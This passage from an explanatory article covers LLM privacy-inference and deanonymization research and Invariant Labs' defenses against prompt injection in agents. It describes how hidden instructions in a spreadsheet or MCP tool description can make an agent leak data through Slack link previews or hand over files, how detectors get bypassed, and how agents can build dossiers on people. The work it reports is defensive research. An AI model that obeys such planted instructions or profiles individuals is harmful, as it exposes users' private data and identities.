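At the time, the providers' models did little to prevent profiling. Meta's Llama 2 refused none of the requests, Anthropic's Claude models refused 2.8 percent and Google's PaLM 2 models refused 10.7 percent. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on subjects such as domestic violence, so a safety filter not aimed at profiling may have caused them. Refusal rates still varied widely in *HearSay Benchmark* (January 2026), which tested whether models would guess personal facts from the sound of a voice. GPT-4o-Audio refused every request to guess a speaker's weight, but most open models refused almost nothing, so an attacker refused by one model could switch to another.

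The other defense was to remove personal details before the model saw the text. The group used a commercial tool from Microsoft Azure to find names, places, dates, ages, numbers and similar items, and replaced everything it found with asterisks. GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55 percent accuracy, down from about 86 percent, even though the tool was supposed to remove every mention of a place. The reason can be seen in the results by difficulty, which cover the five attributes the tool could target: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

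| Difficulty of the label | GPT-4, original text (%) | GPT-4, masked text (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: stated outright | 85.0 | 43.9 |
| 2: follows directly | 78.2 | 59.2 |
| 3: needs some reasoning | 77.9 | 64.2 |
| 4: may need a web search | 84.2 | 52.6 |
| 5: hard even with a search | 69.2 | 61.5 |

Masking worked best where the user had stated the fact. At level 3 it lowered GPT-4's score by only about 14 points, because the tool's list doesn't include clues such as local slang or a mention of a hook turn. Level 4 often depends on the name of a local event or shop, which the tool can find and remove. Level 5 has only 13 labels in this test, so one more or one fewer correct answer would change the score by almost eight points.

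### Using the attacker as an editor

The same four researchers then used the model's ability to infer personal details to protect privacy. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a comment by someone who walked over to see the "left shark" live after their final exams. The phrase refers to a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl in Glendale, Arizona. The comment contains no place name to mask, but a model that can infer the location can also identify the words that reveal it.

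Their method uses two models in a loop. The first tries to infer the writer's attributes and explains its reasoning. The second uses that explanation to rewrite the revealing passages in vaguer terms. The first model then tries again on the new version, and the loop ends when it can infer nothing more or after a set number of rounds.

On 426 of the shorter Reddit profiles, GPT-4 inferred 86.7 percent of the attributes from the original text, 66.3 percent after Azure's masking, and 41.6 percent after five rounds of rewriting. Rewriting hid precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city in 1.3 percent of cases, compared with 24.6 percent after masking, but it still named the right country in 46.1 percent. When the group removed the attacking model and asked GPT-4 to anonymize the text repeatedly, the result after five rounds was about ten points worse.

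Readers also preferred the rewritten text. Fifty participants judged whether they would use the anonymized version in an online conversation, and the rewritten texts scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.37 for the masked ones.

Anonymizing text this way doesn't guarantee privacy. As with adversarial training, resisting one attacker doesn't prove that the text will resist a stronger one, which the paper acknowledges. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, which served as the attacker. They should also be better at anonymizing text, since larger models did this better in the study, but an edited comment stays online while attackers keep improving. Sending text to a company's model for anonymization also reveals it to that company. The group found that Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which people can run on their own hardware, anonymized text almost as well as GPT-4.

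Removing personal details to protect a user's privacy can also make a chatbot less useful to that user. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models on eleven benchmarks and found that the more capable ones lost the most performance when personal details were missing from their input.

### From attributes to identities

Vechev's group also studied photographs. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) used images whose clues did not come from pictures of people, and again found that more capable models inferred more. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) extends the attack to a person's whole photo collection, combining clues from several images.

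Other researchers have since moved from inferring facts about a writer to identifying the writer. In February 2026, eight months after Snyk bought Invariant Labs, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues published *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, which cites *Beyond Memorization* as prior work for the first step of its method. Tramèr is one of the authors, and they thank Staab and Vero for extensive feedback.

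In one experiment, researchers tried to match 987 people's LinkedIn profiles to their accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, among about 89,000 active users. A model first summarized what each account revealed about its owner. A search then picked the 100 accounts most similar to each LinkedIn profile, another model chose the likeliest, and a stronger model checked the match and rated its confidence. An attacker can discard matches with low ratings. With the cutoff set so that 99 percent of the remaining matches were right, the method found 45.1 percent of the people. Similarity search alone found 4.4 percent, and an older technique that compares lists of attributes found 0.1 percent.

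The attack works much better on people who have written more. When the researchers split each Reddit user's film discussions into two artificial accounts and tried to match them, they found only 2.8 percent of users at the same 99 percent cutoff. With a looser cutoff, where 90 percent of matches were right, they found 3.1 percent of the users who mentioned one film in both accounts and 48.1 percent of those who mentioned ten or more.

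Lermen and colleagues also gave an AI agent with web search the summarized profiles of 338 Hacker News users. It named 226 of them correctly and 25 incorrectly, for $1 to $4 each. These users had all linked their real identities on their profiles, and the researchers removed the links for the test. People who link their identities are probably less careful than people who want to stay anonymous, so the success rate on truly anonymous accounts is likely to be lower, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers expect the share of wrong guesses to change less.

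By November 2026 the strongest models could sometimes name a writer without searching. Iyyer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, showed models a single text and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, none of which had been public. It also gave the right username for 69 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. Other models did much worse on the reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol named 22.3 percent of the reviewers and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4 percent, according to a Chinese news report on the study, *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026).

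The model's success at recognizing an author depended on how much of that person's writing was in its training data. The reviews were new to the model, but it could recognize their authors from other things they had written. This complicates the 2023 paper's distinction between memorization and inference.

The newest study, *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (Paleka, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), checked its findings with the people it profiled, a confirmation that the 2023 labels lacked. Tramèr is again an author. The study used an agent that writes a dossier on a person from sources anyone can query online. Agents matched professional investigators in answering intrusive questions about volunteers' families, relationships and location, at an eighteenth of the cost. The agent worked out one man's street and house number from the letters and digits in his email domain. In another case, it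 compared two relationship timelines and exposed an affair that the volunteer had thought well hidden.

According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper, the agent profiled about 140 people, and the 89 who read their whole dossier rated its accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average. The volunteers had agreed to be investigated, so people with more to hide may not have taken part. Even so, 27 percent of those 89 thought the information could seriously harm them or someone close to them.

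## How did this research shape what Invariant Labs built?

*AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, a July 2024 paper by Balunović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, is the clearest record of the company's approach. At the time, most defenses against prompt injection tried to recognize malicious text. Developers collected examples of it and used them to write better instructions for the model, retrain the model, or train a separate detector. Balunović and colleagues argue that such defenses are best-effort and miss attacks unlike the examples. In 2024, for instance, a researcher showed that instructions could be hidden in invisible characters, which were not among the examples used to train existing detectors. The group instead proposed letting the agent read anything and restricting what it can do afterwards.

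### The analyzer

The restriction comes from a security analyzer, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. Before a tool call runs, the analyzer checks the agent's trace, which is the sequence of user messages, agent messages, tool calls and tool outputs, including the proposed call. If the trace matches any rule written by a developer, the analyzer raises an error and blocks the call. It can also check old logs for violations that nobody noticed.

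Each rule has variables and conditions. The analyzer tries every way of assigning trace entries to the variables, and the rule matches if some assignment makes all the conditions true. With two variables and a trace of ten entries, there are at most 100 combinations. A condition can be a comparison, such as whether a call uses the email tool, or any Python function that returns true or false.

The most important condition is the flow operator, a → b, which is true if a comes before b in the trace (there are positions i < j with ti = a and tj = b). The arrow shows only that the agent had seen a by the time it reached b, not that anything from a ended up in b. An agent can't pass on what it has not yet read, so within one trace the arrow covers every real flow of data, but it also holds in some cases where no data flowed. Interval bounds on neural networks are sound in the same way and raise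 false alarms for a similar reason, although the paper does not draw that comparison.

### A private spreadsheet and a chat message

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to read customer feedback in a private spreadsheet and send them a summary of the five most negative comments on Slack, a workplace chat service. Although the message goes only to the user, it can leak data, because Slack automatically fetches a preview of any link in a message and a web address can carry data. A hostile customer could hide instructions in the feedback form that make the agent put the spreadsheet's contents in a link, and fetching the preview would then leak them. The group reproduced the attack on two widely used agent systems, and the providers fixed the vulnerability.

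The rule against this attack has two variables, a tool output and a tool call. It matches if:

- the output comes before the call,
- the output came from a tool that reads Google Sheets or Google Docs, and
- the call sends a Slack message with link previews turned on.

Suppose the trace contains the user's request (t1), a call to read the spreadsheet (t2), the spreadsheet's contents (t3) and a proposed Slack message with previews on (t4). Assigning t3 to the output and t4 to the call makes all three conditions true, so the analyzer blocks the message. None of the conditions depends on the text in the spreadsheet, so no wording of that text can get around the rule.

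A spreadsheet with only genuine comments produces the same four entries, so the analyzer blocks that message too. The false alarm is a minor problem here because the summary can still be sent. Invariant Labs suggested returning the error to the agent or asking a person to confirm the action, and an agent that gets the error could resend the summary with previews off, which the rule allows.

### What the guarantee covers

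The analyzer guarantees that the agent never completes an action that breaks a written rule. Whether the rules are sufficient depends on who writes them. The Slack rule does nothing if the agent reads the same data from an email attachment or posts it to a different chat service. It also fails if the agent saves the data to a file in one session and sends it in another, unless the developer has listed that file as a source.

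Even a simple rule is easy to get wrong. One of the paper's example rules is meant to stop an agent that has read a document containing personal information from emailing anyone except the document's owner. As printed, the rule instead blocks emails to the owner.

A similar slip appears in the launch post for Guardrails, the product that Invariant Labs released in April 2025. One rule is meant to block email to addresses outside the company. Read as an ordinary regular expression, its pattern checks only the first character after the @ sign, so it lets through any domain that starts with a letter found in "ourcompany.com", including outlook.com and yahoo.com. Another rule in the same post does this check correctly. These rules are illustrations, so they don't show how well customers wrote their own, but the analyzer would have enforced the faulty versions as reliably as correct ones.

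*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a system from Google, is designed to catch such mistakes. A language model turns a security request in plain English into policy code and a list of formal constraints, and a program verifier then tries to prove that the code satisfies the constraints. This would expose a reversed comparison if the constraints were right, but the same misunderstanding could affect both the code and the constraints, because a language model writes both. In the experiments, a language model also supplied the facts that the policy checks while the agent runs.

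A rule that relies on a classifier inherits the classifier's errors. One example rule in *Invariant Guardrails*, the download page for Invariant Labs' software, blocks an email if the agent has already visited a web page and a prompt injection detector scores that page above 0.7. An attack that scores 0.6 gets through. Deleting the line with the detector would stop such attacks, but the rule would then block every email the agent tries to send after opening any web page.

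The lab's privacy research suggests another weakness of detectors. Guardrails includes a detector for personal information such as names, addresses and phone numbers, which a developer can use to stop an agent from emailing text that contains such details. The comment about waiting for a hook turn would pass because it contains no such details, even though it gave away the writer's city. A flow rule doesn't have to recognize what is private, so one that forbids all outside email once the agent has read the inbox would stop the comment.

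This comparison is an inference from the two lines of work. Neither the 2024 paper nor the launch post mentions attribute inference, so the fit between the two lines of work is not evidence that one led to the other.

### How little the paper tested

The paper's only measurement is a test of another company's detector, ProtectAI's, on five rows of invented customer feedback. The detector got three rows right. It flagged a harmless comment that mentioned a token, giving it a score of 0.99, and missed a comment that told the agent to put a data-carrying link in its summary. The detector can therefore make both kinds of error, but five rows are too few to estimate how often.

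Balunović and colleagues illustrate the analyzer with four short case studies, each with a rule and an explanation of what it should prevent. They don't report a larger test of how many attacks it stops, how many harmless actions it blocks or how much it slows the agent down. The missing attack count matters least, since the guarantee follows from how the analyzer works. The number of blocked harmless actions matters much more, because a rule that forbids every action would be perfectly secure but would leave the agent unable to do anything.

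### AgentDojo

A month earlier, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a much larger test, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer co-wrote the paper and listed both ETH and Invariant Labs as affiliations. Tramèr was the senior author.

AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security tests:

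40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629

Ordinary code checks the final state of the environment to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted. The group did not use a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

In 2024, the models solved fewer than 66 percent of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25 percent of cases against the best agents, but an attack that addressed both the user and the model by name succeeded against GPT-4o 47.7 percent of the time. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions.

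The group also tried several defenses on GPT-4o. ProtectAI's detector, the one that failed in the five-row test, cut the attack success rate to 8 percent. Its bigger problem was false alarms, which made the agent fail many legitimate tasks. The detector therefore looks better at catching attacks in AgentDojo than in the five-row test, although none of AgentDojo's attacks was designed to evade it.

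A simple filter did slightly better, at 7.5 percent. The model chooses the tools it needs before reading any outside data, then loses access to the rest. An agent that only has to summarize email then can't send any. Like the analyzer, the filter limits actions and ignores what the text looks like. The filter fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance, or when the tools for the task are also enough for the attack, as they are in 17 percent of the tests.

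AgentDojo also has a documented link to research on adversarial examples. Debenedetti and colleagues designed it so that others could add new attacks, arguing that it's easy to build a defense that stops any fixed set of attacks. Here they cite a 2020 paper by Tramèr and three colleagues on adapting attacks to particular defenses against adversarial examples, not the SRI Lab's proofs. The SRI Lab had reached a similar conclusion in its work on federated learning, when it broke three defenses.

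The benchmark won a $50,000 first prize in the SafeBench competition in 2025, according to Balunović. Researchers still use it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers in all four environments.

### Fides and the price of flow rules

Researchers at Microsoft later used the AgentDojo benchmark to measure an approach similar to the analyzer, which the AgentDojo paper itself did not test. The system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When an agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If three people may read one document and only two of them may read another, only those two may read a summary of both. A policy then checks the labels before each tool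 call. For example, it can forbid a bank transfer if untrusted text might have influenced the decision to make it.

Costa and colleagues first applied such policies to a basic agent. Everything the agent reads goes into its conversation history, so one untrusted email makes every later decision untrusted. The arrow in the 2024 paper works in much the same way, though a developer using that analyzer could write narrower rules.

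Their own system, Fides, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. When the agent has to send a summary of some emails, that model sees only a placeholder for their contents. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary into another placeholder, which the first model attaches to the message. Untrusted text can still distort the summary, but it can't change which tool the agent uses or who receives the message.

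The table shows their results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored, and the percentages are for tasks without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks done (%) | Travel (%) | Banking (%) | Slack (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no policies | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
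| Fides, with policies | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Policies on the basic agent stopped every attack, but the agent completed far fewer banking and Slack tasks. Fides recovered some of that loss, completing an average of 50 percent of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42 percent for the basic agent under the same policies. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model, Fides's lead grew to 16 percentage points. The travel environment was the exception, because the policies allowed many of its tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders.

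The zeros depend on good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company wouldn't have a list of attacks to work from. Fides also doesn't prevent indirect leaks, since someone who can watch which tools the agent calls may learn something about the data behind its choices.

Costa and colleagues cite the 2024 paper and note that an extended version of Fides could also enforce that paper's policies. They also cite another 2024 paper, by Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev, on forcing a model's output into a set format. Fides can use this technique to limit the second model to answering yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to pass on instructions. The tests above did not include this technique.

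### Where the idea came from

Balunović and colleagues describe the analyzer as an extension of program analysis to AI agents. For the flow rules, they cite a 2003 survey of information flow security, a field that studies whether private data in a program can reach a public output. They cite none of their own papers on certified robustness, federated learning or attribute inference. The lab's robustness proofs also came out of program analysis, so the proofs and the analyzer may simply both draw on that field.

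Invariant Labs wrote in July 2024 that its rule language was inspired by Open Policy Agent (OPA), a tool from outside the lab. Companies use OPA's policy language, Rego, to control access to cloud systems. When Beurer-Kellner announced Guardrails on the forum Hacker News, posting as lbeurerkellner in *Show HN*, he wrote that the idea's origins "go back to OPA/Rego".

The 2024 paper cites only one of the founders' own earlier works, a 2023 post for the LVE (language model vulnerabilities and exposures) project. LVE Repository's *What is the LVE Project?* describes a public record of these vulnerabilities and exposures, with the exact prompts, settings and model versions that trigger each one. In the post, Balunović and Beurer-Kellner examined how well safety filters based on language models work. The 2024 paper cites it as evidence that attackers can automatically write prompts that get past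 a detector. This citation is the best-documented link between the founders' earlier work and the analyzer, and it supports the argument against detectors more than the design of the rules.

Invariant Labs' *About* page credits the team with building both LVE and LMQL, a programming language for working with language models. Fischer and Beurer-Kellner developed LMQL at the SRI Lab. It lets programmers mix prompts with ordinary code and limit what the model may write. According to *Prompting Is Programming* (2022), it cut computing costs by up to 80 percent in case studies. LMQL and the analyzer both put written constraints around a model that nobody can fully predict, and both have a syntax close to Python. The 2024 paper doesn't cite LMQL, however, so LMQL's influence on the analyzer is plausible but undocumented.

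In the spin-off announcement, Fischer wrote that WIRED, MIT Technology Review and the Swiss newspaper NZZ had covered the founders' research, and that it had drawn attention from NIST (the US standards agency) and the Future of Privacy Forum. He did not say which papers had received this coverage or attention.

The MIT Technology Review coverage was probably of a study on stealing watermarks, the hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written, because the SRI Lab's news archive lists an article about it. That study isn't part of any of the three research lines. Balunović writes that Wired featured his doctoral work, but he doesn't name the paper. The attribute inference study is the most likely candidate, and it would also interest a privacy forum, but both matches are guesses. Even a confirmed match would show only that the research drew attention, which is weaker evidence of influence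 than a citation or shared code.

### From the analyzer to Guardrails

The link between the analyzer and Guardrails is much firmer. Guardrails uses the same rule format and arrow, its code is in the repository named in the 2024 paper, and the part that checks rules is still called the analyzer. The main addition was a proxy, described in Invariant Labs' *Guardrails in Gateway*, that intercepts each request to a model or tool and applies the rules, so developers can add Guardrails without changing the agent's own code. Guardrails also covers problems other than data leaks, such as an agent that keeps retrying the same call.

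The company's best-known security finding concerned a different kind of attack, which it named tool poisoning. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and each tool comes with a description that the model reads. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) warned that an attacker could hide instructions in these descriptions, which users often don't see in full. It showed that a poisoned tool could make Cursor, a popular coding agent, hand over private files. In a second test, one tool's description changed how Cursor used a trusted email tool from another provider. A provider can also change a description after the user has approved it.

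The 2024 analyzer was not designed to handle poisoned tool descriptions. Its traces contain messages, tool calls and tool outputs, but no tool descriptions, so a flow rule can't use a poisoned description as its source. A rule could still block the harmful action itself, for example by limiting who may receive email. The company recommended controls on data moving between providers, which fit its flow rules, but it also recommended showing users the full tool descriptions and checking that they have not changed. It also built a scanner for problems in MCP tools.

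The programmer Simon Willison called the interference between tools "a huge issue" and said it arises because language models readily trust any convincing text. He also warned against combining private data, untrusted instructions and a way to send data out. A flow rule can block that combination.

### After the sale to Snyk

When Snyk bought the company in June 2025, it highlighted Guardrails, the research on tool poisoning and the ability to scan MCP tools. Of these, the scanner is the easiest to trace after the acquisition. By October 2025, Snyk was offering customers an experimental product called Snyk MCP-Scan. In March 2026, it opened a preview of Agent Scan, which checks the tools and add-on skills that coding agents use (Snyk, 2026).

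The same release introduced a private preview of Agent Guard, which stops an agent's destructive commands while the agent is working. A separate Policy Agent turns policies written in plain English into rules that software can enforce. Customers would then not have to write patterns like the faulty email rule themselves, but the translation could introduce mistakes.

In June 2026, Snyk (2026) announced Evo Agentic Development Security, which checks an agent's tools, enforces policies on its actions and scans the code it writes. Snyk reported that one in 12 developers with MCP tools installed had at least one serious security finding. The figure comes from Snyk's own analysis of data from nearly 9,700 developer environments, and Snyk sells a product to address such findings.

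The 2024 analyzer already blocked agents' actions before they ran, but neither 2026 release mentions Invariant Labs or states whether the new products use its rule language or flow operator.
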